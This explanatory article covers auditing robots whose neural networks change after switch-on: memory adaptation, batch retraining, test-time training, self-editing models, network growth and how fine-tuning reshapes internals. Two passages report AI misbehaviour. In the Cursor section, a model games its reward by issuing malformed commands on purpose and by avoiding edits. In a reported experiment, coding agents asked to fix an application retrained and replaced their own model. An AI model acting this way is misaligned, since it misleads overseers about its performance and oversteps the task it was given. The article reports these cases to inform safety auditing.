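# Auditing the Safety of Robots Whose Neural Networks Keep Changing After They Are Switched On

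## What changes in a robot's neural network after it is switched on?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of adjustable numbers and only slightly on rules that a programmer wrote. Many robots now use one to turn camera images, joint readings and instructions into movement. Before a robot works near people, its maker or an outside examiner may audit it for safety, and the usual methods assume that the network has stopped learning. But some robots' networks keep changing after the robots start work, so they gradually become different from the versions that the examiners tested.

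A network consists of simple computing elements, the units, and the connections between them. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. In the plainest design, unit *j* computes

*h_j* = *g*(Σ_i *w_ji* · *h_i* + *b_j*)

where the *h_i* are the outputs of the units that feed into it, the *w_ji* are the weights on those connections, *b_j* is an adjustable offset (usually counted among the weights) and *g* is a fixed function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. The values *h* are the network's activations. They last only as long as it takes to process one input, and a robot computes fresh ones many times a second, whereas the weights stay. People also talk of "activating" a robot when they turn it on. That moment is the robot's switch-on, which has nothing to do with the activations inside the network.

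Weights start out as random numbers. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, equates learning with updating the weights, and a model's knowledge with a snapshot of them. A snapshot, which engineers also call a checkpoint, is a saved copy of all the weights and the network's structure. For a current robot model, it is a file containing several billion numbers.

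Developers normally ship one version of a network and don't change its weights afterward. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new tends to overwrite what the network learned before. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models. Another reason is security, because hostile users could retrain a model that updated its weights on every user's feedback. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* quotes Gabe Goodhart, the company's chief architect of AI open innovation, on a third reason, trust: "Modern AI relies on static weights to build trust." Goodhart says that if it worked yesterday, it should work today.

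### What an audit asserts

An audit uses evidence to support a claim that a system has a safety property, such as "the arm never exceeds this speed near a person". The evidence may be test runs, measurements inside the network or a mathematical proof. Auditors also have to state which system the audit covers and how long the finding holds, though they can be less careful about both when the network is frozen. A snapshot of the network's weights identifies the system exactly, and anyone can check later that the robot still runs it. Test results from March still apply in November, provided that the robot's surroundings and mechanical parts have not changed much.

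Once the network changes, neither point holds automatically. If the examiners tested weights θ₀ and the robot now runs weights θ₁, the test results remain true of θ₀, but the auditor needs a further argument to say anything about θ₁. The argument might be, for example, that the two networks differ too little to matter, or that the update could not have affected the property in question. An opinion column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, argues similarly that if a language model's weights keep changing, an evaluation before release shows only what the model could do on the day of the test.

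This worry is about as old as the idea of a learning machine. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, but might still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the user aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Auditors of frozen networks accept that they don't fully understand what happens inside them and rely on predicting their behaviour from how they behaved in the past. Such predictions are only reliable if the network hasn't changed since that behaviour was observed.

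How bad this gets depends on what changes. It helps to write the robot's action as

*a* = *f_S*(*o*, *m*; θ)

where *o* is what the sensors report now, *m* is whatever the robot has stored from earlier, θ stands for the weights and *S* for the structure, meaning which units exist and how they connect. The memory *m* can change while all else stays fixed. The weights can change, either in occasional batches or continuously during use. In a few designs *S* changes too.

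### Memory changes, weights stay fixed

*RMA* (short for Rapid Motor Adaptation) shows how far a walking robot can adapt with frozen weights. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a controller for the A1, a small four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree. They trained it entirely in simulation, where the program has access to facts that a real robot cannot read from its sensors, such as friction, payload and motor strength. One network compressed 17 of these values into a vector of eight numbers, *z*. A second network, the policy, which chooses the robot's actions, used *z*, the robot's present state and its previous action to compute target positions for twelve joints.

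Nobody can supply those 17 numbers on a real hillside, so the team trained a third network to estimate *z* from the last half second of states and actions. This works because a joint moving less far than commanded provides information about the load or the ground. After the robot is switched on, the estimator updates *z* ten times a second while the policy acts a hundred times a second. The robot adjusts in less than a second, whereas an earlier method needed four to eight minutes of data from each new setting. It crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing in any trial and got down the stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, though its training had not included stairs, sinking ground or vegetation.

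This case is easy to audit because the snapshot completely specifies the policy. Only a list of eight numbers changes, and a tester can vary those numbers in bench tests.

Longer memories make a robot harder to test. Most general-purpose robots now run on a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. *VLRLA* (2026) gives such models a memory of earlier attempts and the reward each one earned, and makes every new action depend on that record. The weights stay fixed, but the robot is supposed to get better at its task the longer it works. Two robots with identical weights can then behave differently because their histories differ, and a tester cannot run through every possible history as one can run through eight numbers.

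*Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design, led by the company Skylark Labs, in which the networks freeze when the robot leaves the laboratory and everything it learns in the field goes into a separate store of "competence capsules". Each capsule records one skill and the situation that calls for it. When the robot succeeds at something slightly outside its experience, such as a familiar grasp on an object farther away than usual, it writes a new capsule on its own computer, without a human label or a training step. On a stream of such variations, this raised the success rate from 74.0% to 87.9%. In a simulated sequence of tasks, learning later tasks lowered performance on earlier ones by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 11.4 points for LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of extra weights,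 called an adapter, on top of the network's fixed original weights.

The design has limits that would help an auditor. It stores only successes close to a skill the robot already has, its memory budget is fixed, and it does not cover wholly unfamiliar tasks. But what the robot does still depends on what is stored, so an auditor who saved the weights without the capsules could not reconstruct the robot.

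### Weights updated in batches

When experience does change a robot's weights, it usually does so in rounds. The robots work for a while, then engineers retrain the network on the recordings and install the new version on the robots. The best-known example comes from the American start-up Physical Intelligence. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model that makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles boxes, and a procedure called RECAP that improves the model using its own attempts.

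The robots first attempt the task. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes takes over by remote control to correct a mistake. Next, a second network, the value function *V*, learns to predict from the camera images how far the robot still is from success. It does so under a scoring rule that subtracts one point for every time step and a large penalty for a failed attempt. The two together yield the "advantage" of an action taken at time *t*:

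*A* = (*r_t* + … + *r_{t+N−1}* + *V*(*o_{t+N}*)) − *V*(*o_t*)

Here the *r* are the points scored over the next *N* steps and the *o* are observations. The advantage is high when things went better after the action than the value function predicted. Finally, the policy trains on all the data, with a short text label attached to each action. The label is "Advantage: positive" if *A* exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" if not. Human corrections always get the positive label. When the robot goes back to work, its operators set the label to positive, and the network produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

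On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

A detail of the procedure matters a good deal for auditing. The obvious way to run several rounds is to continue each time from the latest weights. Amin and colleagues instead went back to the original pre-trained snapshot in every round and retrained from there on everything collected so far:

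θ_k = Train(θ_pre, D₀ ∪ D₁ ∪ … ∪ D_k)

with D₀ the human demonstrations and D₁ to D_k the data from each round. They found this useful for avoiding drift over many rounds, though they think that continuing from the last version might also work. It means that every version stands one training run away from a common ancestor, which an auditor can keep on file and compare against. Under the obvious method, version 50 would stand fifty runs away.

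*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) runs such a loop on up to 96 robots at once. It starts from π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, which experts first train on the task. After that, humans only judge attempts and reset the scene. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end, searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar-looking stretches, and trains the shared policy more heavily on what the successful robots did in those stretches. The success rate for packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Across five tasks, with 120 trials each, the final policies succeeded 93.3% to 99.2% of the time on robots that had contributed no training data.

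The robots in the fleet do not wait for one another, so they may run different versions of the policy during learning. An audit of "the robot" then concerns a population of slightly different networks, and an auditor who examines one machine learns only about that machine's version.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that updating a robot's policy in batches allows independent validation between updates. Methods like RECAP, for example, alternate between collecting data, updating the policy offline and validating it on the robot. How much an auditor can validate depends on the time between updates, which in software has become very short. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor retrains its programming assistant on the reactions of live users. A full cycle, including a run through the company's test suites,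 takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several new versions in one day. Cursor retrains its code-completion model in much the same way, and contrasts this with other providers, which it says release a new model every few months.

Cursor's experience also shows that updates can introduce new faults between versions. The company at first discarded training examples in which Composer had issued a malformed command. The model was therefore never penalized for malformed commands on hard tasks, and it learned to issue them on purpose when it was likely to fail. In another case, the reward depended partly on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking the user a question instead of attempting a risky edit, and it began to edit less often. Engineers caught this through monitoring and changed the reward. Both faults arose from the updates, so examining the first snapshot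 would not have revealed them. A robot trained on success labels could presumably acquire similar habits, but its errors would be physical.

### Weights updated during use

Test-time training and related methods adjust a network without pausing its work, using the inputs it is currently processing. The program computes an error signal that needs no human label, works out how each weight contributed to it, and changes the weights before or while the network answers. Singh and colleagues note in their survey of rival methods that these changes are usually temporary, which limits how far the network can change. It also means that the weights behind a particular action may be gone by the time an investigator asks about it, unless someone logged them.

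Google Research has built longer-lasting versions for language models. Its Titans design, as Transformer explains, runs a small memory module alongside a large frozen core, and the module changes its own weights whenever the input differs from its predictions. In Nested Learning, Google's later framework, some parts of the network change quickly to follow the immediate context, others change slowly, and the deepest layers hardly change. According to IBM, the prototype did better than a standard design on language and reasoning tests, though Goodhart does not think it resolves forgetting. With Titans, at least, an auditor can identify which part of the network changes.

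SEAL, a system that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented in June 2025, has the model take part in its own retraining. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, sets out the logic. Faced with a task, the language model writes a "self-edit", which consists of training data *D* and training settings *H*. A fixed procedure *U* then applies them:

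θ′ = *U*(θ; *D*, *H*)

The changed model attempts the task. An outer training loop then rewards the self-edits that led to a correct answer, so the model gradually learns to write better ones.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), the original paper, tested this on ARC, a collection of visual puzzles, with a small model of about one billion weights. The team sampled 15 self-edits for each of 11 training puzzles and reinforced those that worked. The model then wrote five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles, and 29 of the 40 (72.5%) led to the right answer. Without the outer loop the figure was 20%, and with no weight update at all it was zero. The improvement is large, but the test was small, and the team had picked puzzles that it knew a model of this size could solve after suitable training. Nobody has shown SEAL on a robot, but the test does establish that a model can write its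 own training material and change a great deal as a result. An auditor of such a model cannot inspect the training data in advance because it does not exist yet.

Weights can also change even when no designer planned it. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) reports experiments in which coding agents, asked only to fix a faulty application, retrained and replaced the model they ran on.

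### Structure that grows

Xie (2026) observes in *SoftModel* that engineers fix a deployed network's structure before training (how many units there are, how they connect and what inputs they accept) and its weights after training. Most work on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use and builds on what it learned before, tries to let only the weights change. Xie wants the structure to change too, and has built an experimental system that adds new units without altering the network's behaviour at the moment of insertion. A changed version goes into service only if it outperforms the current one on recent data not used in training.

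For robots, the clearest example of structural growth is CLARE. Römer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE*, start from a pre-trained vision-language-action model and attach small adapters to some of its layers as the robot takes on new tasks. The original weights stay as they were. Where an adapter is in use, the layer's output is the old output plus a correction:

*M*(*x*) = *M*_pre(*x*) + *A*(*x*)

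The system automatically determines which layers need new adapters. For each task, it trains a small network per layer, called a discriminator, to reconstruct the activations typical of that task. The discriminator reconstructs other activations poorly. When a new task arrives, the system measures each existing discriminator's error on the new activations, relative to its usual error. If the errors of all the discriminators in a layer exceed a threshold, that layer gets a new adapter. Otherwise, it reuses an existing one. Each task requires a new adapter in at least one layer, and in the experiments a task added about 2% to the number of weights. The team tested the method on a standard simulated benchmark and on five real-world tasks, and the robot learned new tasks without catastrophic forgetting of the old ones.

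While the robot works, the discriminator with the smallest error on the current input determines which adapter acts in each layer. The old weights never change, but the set of candidates grows with every task, so an input that once led to one adapter may later lead to a different one. A test run before the latest addition covers all the old parts but not the selection between old and new ones. However, CLARE needs a person to demonstrate each new task, so an operator can schedule each addition and an auditor can attend.

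Other designs remove units as well as add them. *Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning* (2026) examined such networks as they learned from a stream of data. The best of them stayed accurate and able to learn while their size remained nearly constant. A steady number of units therefore doesn't show that a network is unchanged, because new units may have replaced old ones. These experiments used supervised learning and did not involve robots.

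### What robots in service do in late 2026

Most of this has yet to reach working robots. Singh and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the leading vision-language-action models are frozen at deployment and improve only through central retraining. Their paper promotes an alternative, which gives them a reason to emphasize the contrast, but manufacturers' reports agree with them. The Californian company Figure sent a humanoid running its Helix 2.5 network into 30 homes the robot had never seen, to make beds, fold towels and tidy up. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, Figure used a fixed version of the network for each task and adapted nothing between homes.

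Manufacturers can also update a robot's network after it is switched on, and this is getting easier. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (13 October 2026) announced the launch of a service that lets customers upload recordings from their own robots, fine-tune a model on them (train it further) and run the result on hosted servers. The company says it can update the underlying models rapidly. Because the network is in a data centre, an auditor cannot tell which version is running by inspecting the robot, so someone has to record which version was in use on which day.

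Learning from robots at work is still more a plan than a practice. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* (September 2026) describes the hope for a cycle in which working robots produce the data that makes them better. It quotes Deepak Pathak, head of the robotics company Skild, on the "chicken-and-egg problem" that a robot must be useful before anyone will deploy it but needs a lot of data to become useful. The 96-robot fleet suggests that the cycle can work once a policy already succeeds most of the time.

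Unitree's marketing phrase "self-evolving robots" can mislead. According to TechRadar's *The beginning of The Matrix* (2026), it means an AI system that writes code and simulations for the robots, while people still give feedback and judge performance. This would produce new versions faster, but it does not require a robot to change its own neural network while working. Factory equipment is a little ahead in one respect. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) lists a continual-learning feature from MVTec, a maker of industrial vision software, for adapting to changing production conditions.

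Learning on a robot's own chip has a longer history in research than in products. *When neuro-robots go wrong* (2023) reviews machines that imitate the nervous system. These machines often use Hebbian learning, a rule that strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together and needs no central training program. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate nerve cells, suit such rules in principle. But the review's main example of one on a robot, IBM's TrueNorth, has had the more modest job of running image-recognition networks on autonomous machines, chiefly because it draws little power.

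Researchers keep working towards robots that adjust on the spot. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (November 2026) presented work by Ying Wang, Yann LeCun and colleagues on a world model (a network that predicts the consequences of actions) that responds, while planning, to surprises such as an object that weighs less than expected. For now, though, an auditor should expect a robot in service to have frozen weights and perhaps a growing memory, and to receive an occasional new version from the manufacturer.

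### Whether the weights need to change at all

Deployed robots may never need to update their own weights. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set out this case, before arguing against it, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). A language model can already learn a good deal within a session from its context window, the material it can take into account at once. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become productive. If a context window could hold six months of work experience, the model would learn the job without any change to its weights.

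Patel doubts that this scales. The stored context grows with everything the model takes in, whereas human memory compresses experience, and Patel thinks this compression helps people generalise. What one copy of the model learns in context is also unavailable to other copies unless it is added to the weights. The most useful information, such as what users want and which mistakes the model tends to make, becomes available only in deployment.

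Researchers disagree about how serious an obstacle the lack of continual learning is. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shares Patel's view that it is a serious one, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said the problem may be easier than it seems. Amodei's colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution within 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI considers the question a distraction and expects larger versions of current systems to become indistinguishable from ones that learn as people do.

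RECAP and the 96-robot fleet got large gains from putting experience into the weights. But The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company's next model, π0.7, matched the specially retrained π∗0.6 versions at laundry, espresso and boxes with a single general network, so a better starting snapshot can make some of the later updating unnecessary. Unlike office software, robots rely on video, which, as Patel points out in a different discussion, fills a context window much faster than text does. Six months of a robot's working life would be very hard to hold in context, so it seems fair to expect that robot makers will keep sending experience back to the weights, at least in batches, whatever happens with language models.

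## How does a network reorganise internally as it learns and grows?

Robot makers update a network's weights from experience through many small corrections, each based on a few examples. Researchers have studied what such corrections do inside a network, mostly in language models and small image classifiers, which are easier than robots to copy, rerun and take apart. Sometimes a network rebuilds some of its internal mechanisms within a short stretch of training, and sometimes it keeps nearly all of them and changes only how strongly it uses each one. An auditor would much prefer the second case, because earlier findings about the network would still partly apply.

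### One training step

The error that training tries to reduce on an example *x* is called the loss, *L*. For every weight, the program calculates how much the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. These slopes together form the gradient, ∇*L*, and the program moves each weight a short distance downhill:

θ ← θ − η ∇*L*(*x*)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Because all inputs pass through the same weights, a step taken for one example also changes the network's output *f* on others. For another input *x*′ the change is roughly

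Δ*f*(*x*′) ≈ −η ∇*f*(*x*′) · ∇*L*(*x*)

The product on the right is large when the network's outputs for the two inputs depend on the same weights in similar ways. A correction for gripping a wet glass will probably affect the grip on a dry one, and may affect the grip on a person's hand. The formula does not confine the effect to the behaviour the engineers wanted to improve.

Some weights affect a network's output far more than others. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, measured this with the Fisher information *F*, a matrix describing how sensitive the output is to each weight and combination of weights. If training changes the weights by δ, the output probabilities shift by an amount roughly proportional to δᵀ*F*δ. The size of an update is therefore a poor guide to its effect, because a tiny change in a sensitive direction can alter behaviour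 more than a large change elsewhere.

Even identifying which weights moved is not simple. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, studied language models of up to seven billion weights during reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its outputs score. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% stayed exactly the same in the copy of the network that does the computing.

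The reason is that the training program keeps a precise 32-bit copy of the weights and rounds it to 16 bits to run the network. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.02/256, or 0.00008, before its rounded value changes. A typical step was 0.000003, so the change would take about 26 steps in the same direction to show. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) confirms the contrast between precise and rounded values in a model of 30 billion weights, where only 0.54% of the precise values stayed the same after an update in one run. An auditor who compares 16-bit snapshots taken one step apart will therefore see almost no change, even though nearly every weight has changed slightly in the 32-bit copy.

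### Sudden reorganisation

Small steps can add up to an abrupt change. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They contain components called attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" before, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". It depends on a second head in an earlier layer, which records, for each token, the token before it.

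Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed within a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. For large models, that is 1% to 2% of the way through. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text. The team measured this by how much lower the prediction error was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) and then stayed there.

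The change also made some predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the first appearance of "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had led to "Dursley". So a reorganisation that greatly improves a network overall can still worsen particular existing behaviours.

In small models, the evidence for a causal link is strong. Removing the induction heads took away almost all of this ability in attention-only models, and an altered design that let one-layer models form such heads gave them the ability too. For large models, the evidence was only correlational, from about 15 snapshots per model. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) later reduced a simplified model to 19 quantities and found that three of them, which together make an induction head, drive the sudden drop in error. *What needs to go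 right for an induction head?* (2024) found that some first-layer heads that had helped early in training were irrelevant by the end, when cutting their direct link to the output lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. If an examiner had correctly identified these heads as important early in training, that finding would no longer have held by the end.

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later becomes able to handle new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a small network that had learned to add two numbers *a* and *b* modulo 113 (sums start again from zero at 113, as hours do at 12). It had seen 30% of all possible pairs. They found that it turns numbers into angles and scores each possible answer *c* by

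Σ_k cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

with five values of *k*. All five cosines reach their maximum together when *c* is the right answer, and for other answers they largely cancel out.

Once the team knew the final algorithm, they could go back through the training run and test how much the network relied on it at each stage. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the pairs it was trained on. It then built the algorithm until about pass 9,400, while its error on both familiar and new pairs stayed flat. Its error on new pairs fell suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as it discarded what it had memorised. Someone who tested only the network's answers would therefore have seen no improvement for about 8,000 passes, even though the way it produced them was changing.

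This was a tiny network with an artificial task, and the delay depends on the conditions. With enough training data, errors on familiar and new pairs fall at the same time. Without weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) or something similar, the networks did not grok. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, and their measurements required knowing the finished algorithm, which an auditor of a learning robot would not know.

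### Early experience with lasting effects

The timing of an experience can matter as much as its content. Achille and colleagues trained networks to recognise objects in small photographs, which they blurred for the first part of training to imitate a cataract. Every network then trained for 160 more passes on sharp pictures. If the blur had lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the damage was permanent, and the network made up to three times as many errors as one that had seen only sharp pictures. When the team instead blurred the pictures for a fixed 40 passes at different points in training, the harm was greatest early on, while the network was learning fastest, and there was little or none later.

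Not all disturbances had this effect. Networks recovered fully from a period of training on upside-down pictures. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less harm than blurring them, apparently because the network still learns from blurred pictures that fine detail does not exist.

The Fisher information may explain this. It rose steeply and then fell, even as accuracy kept improving slightly. The network shifted its strong connections from the last layer back to the middle ones if the blur ended early, but not if it ended late. Achille and colleagues call this a loss of "Information Plasticity".

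Early training can have lasting benefits as well as lasting harms. A circuit is a group of components in a network that together perform a particular computation. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) reports that examples chosen to speed up the formation of one circuit gave a language model an advantage that persisted after ordinary training had continued to 100 billion tokens.

A robot that starts from a large pre-trained network has probably passed most such periods before it is switched on. A smudged camera lens in its first week should therefore do less lasting harm than poor images in the original training data would have. This is an inference from small image classifiers, though, and it would not cover a network that starts learning from scratch on the robot, or newly added parts that have not been trained before.

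### Slow change behind steady scores

Until recently, few researchers followed a network's internals over time. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more such work, notes that most studies of circuits examine a single model and often a single snapshot. A single snapshot can be misleading. For example, researchers found that neurons in image classifiers that respond to just one class of object, once considered a promising way to understand these networks, are left over from early training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, credits recent progress to families of open models such as Pythia, whose developers published snapshots from throughout training.

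*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used such snapshots to track features, the patterns in a network's activations that represent something recognisable. Pythia's features tended to detect particular tokens early in training, and later responded to more abstract grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued after test accuracy had levelled off, so a steady score did not mean that the network had stopped changing internally.

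Training after the main run can also add and remove components. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compared several methods of teaching language models to reason. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, kept adding attention heads that contributed to reasoning. Reinforcement learning also added such heads, but some later disappeared.

### Reuse of existing machinery

A good deal of evidence suggests that fine-tuning leaves most of a trained network's internal mechanisms in place. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to count one letter in a string, then fine-tuned them to count another. The networks seemed to lose the old ability, but when fine-tuning had used a low learning rate and the new task allowed a shortcut based on the old one, removing just 5 to 15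 neurons restored it. They concluded that fine-tuning had mostly added a thin "wrapper" around an ability that was still there.

Jain and colleagues then tested models that wrote children's stories, a task closer to ordinary language. After fine-tuning meant to eliminate plot twists, one model still put a twist in 12% of its stories. Thirty steps of training in the opposite direction raised this to 56%. A model that had never learned to write twists also started at 12%, but the same thirty steps raised it only to 31%. Similarly, if a robot's maker uses fine-tuning to train away a dangerous movement, the movement may survive behind a wrapper. Jain and colleagues warn that later training on a seemingly unrelated task can remove the wrapper by accident.

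Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found that fine-tuned versions of a full-sized language model, Llama-7B, reused a circuit from the original. They gave the model sentences about objects in labelled boxes and asked what one of the boxes contained. A circuit of 72 attention heads accounted for all of the original model's 66% accuracy. In three fine-tuned versions, the same heads reproduced 88% to 97% of each version's performance. The two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic also became much better at the box task. Their full circuit had grown to 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72, so a description of the original circuit would have left out more than half of the heads in the new one.

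How much a network reuses existing circuits also depends on the task. Llama-7B could already track boxes fairly well, whereas *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) chose tasks at which the original model did badly. New circuits emerged on those tasks, more through changed connections between components than through new components. Still, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists several further cases of reuse, including one in which training on human preferences bypassed an existing ability but left it intact.

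*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) shows how much the measured change inside a network can depend on the measuring tool. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google language model, on four tasks. He compared each copy with the original using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity between raw activations never fell below 0.96. He then passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them down into many features, few of them active at once. The similarity between these features fell as low as 0.557 in a late layer.

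Some features that changed were unrelated to the task. For example, training on logical inference or school mathematics disturbed features related to computer code. But these counts are small (four of ten features in one case, five of twenty in the other), and the autoencoder switches a feature off completely below a threshold, so slight shifts in the activations can look large. On the other hand, a similarity of 0.96 is a bigger change than it sounds, because it corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found similarities of 0.79 to 0.96 in models fine-tuned on the writings of a stronger model. He considers this a substantial change because the models he checked after reinforcement learning had stayed at 0.9998 or above. A later section discusses whether such shifts are enough to defeat a monitor.

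### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning also seems to change a network less than imitation does by other measures. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that it had changed only 5% to 30% of the weights, spread over nearly all parts of the network. Supervised fine-tuning had changed at least 85%. When they repeated a reinforcement learning run but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got a nearly identical model.

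The share of weights that changes, and so the part an auditor might hope to focus on, depends on how one counts. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Path Not Taken* that Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by less than a fixed amount, which is unreliable when rounding depends on a weight's size. With a corrected count and newer models, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8%. The lowest values for reinforcement learning came from a model with unusually long training. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) likewise found that the changed share grows as training continues.

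Zhu and colleagues call the sparse pattern a "surface artifact". It largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate, which let more changes survive rounding. But five training runs from the same model, with different data and methods, tended to change the same weights. In the layer they examined, two runs shared on average 55% to 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The extra overlap disappeared when they re-expressed the original weights in a mathematically equivalent form, which suggests that the starting network determines where changes occur. *Sparsity Curse* adds that separate reinforcement-learning runs move the weights in quite different directions. Together, these results suggest that an auditor might be able to predict roughly which weights an update will change, but not what the update will do.

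Evidence from the network's circuits is consistent with the idea that reinforcement learning disrupts existing abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a three-billion-weight model learned to answer science questions through one of these two methods. After reinforcement learning, more attention heads had kept their old role than lost it in most layers. After supervised fine-tuning, every layer had some heads that had lost their old role.

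### Which picture fits a robot's first weeks?

None of these experiments used a robot, so any answer for robots is an inference. For a robot that starts with a large pre-trained network and practises tasks it can already partly do, reuse seems the better guess. Induction heads formed in the first few percent of training from scratch, and grokking took thousands of passes through a small set of examples. A few weeks of fine-tuning at a low learning rate seems closer to the conditions in which Llama-7B kept its 72 heads.

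How much a network changes should also depend on the training method. Mukherjee and colleagues think reinforcement learning changes few weights mainly because the model trains on outputs close to those it already produces. If so, a robot that learns from its own attempts should change less than one that learns from human demonstrations. RECAP, which Physical Intelligence uses for its espresso-making robots, trains on both, so it presumably falls in between.

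Larger reorganisations become more likely when the robot must learn something its original network does badly, when training continues for a long time, or when a small local store of recordings is replayed repeatedly. Repeated replay resembles the conditions for grokking. An auditor could ask about all three conditions before an update, but the answers would only help decide how closely to inspect the network. Reusing existing machinery does not by itself keep a robot safe either, since a small wrapper around that machinery can completely change what the robot does.

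### How a new unit enters unnoticed

Structural growth can leave behaviour exactly as it was, at least for a moment. Xie builds this into his growing network by giving each new unit outgoing weights of zero. Suppose that a layer of units determines the speed *y* of a robot arm, in metres per second:

*y* = Σ_i *v_i* · *h_i* + *v*_new · *h*_new

The *h_i* are the activations of the existing units, and the *v_i* are their outgoing weights. An engineer or an automatic procedure inserts the new unit with random incoming weights and an outgoing weight of *v*_new = 0. The unit contributes zero whatever it computes, so the arm moves exactly as before.

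On the next training example, the arm moves at 0.50 but should move at 0.40. Let the loss be half the squared error and the new unit's activation be 2. The slope of the loss with respect to *v*_new is the error times the activation, 0.10 × 2 = 0.2, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight from 0 to −0.02. If we ignore updates to the other weights, the arm now moves at 0.46 on this input. On a different input that produces an activation of 10 in the new unit, the same weight change lowers the arm's speed by 0.20, even though nobody trained the network on that input.

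The unit's incoming weights do not change in this first step, because their slopes contain *v*_new as a factor, which is still zero. From the second step they change too, and the unit starts to specialise. The incoming weights start out random because, if they and the offset were also zero, a typical unit would always output zero and never learn.

When a new unit is first inserted, the network's output stays the same for every possible input, so behavioural tests cannot detect the change. An auditor can find the unit by comparing the network's structure in two snapshots, or by checking the maker's log, if the maker keeps one. The unit is still hard to judge at this point because its eventual effect depends on later training. Xie reports that, in the settings he measured, the value of added capacity could not be observed before the larger network went into use.

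The same method works for larger additions. A new sensor can be connected with weights of zero, so the network initially ignores it, and LoRA adapters usually contribute nothing at first either. A maker who repeats the safety tests immediately after such an addition will get the same results as before. The tests become informative only after further training, and the maker would have to keep repeating them as that training continues.

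### When a network stops being able to learn

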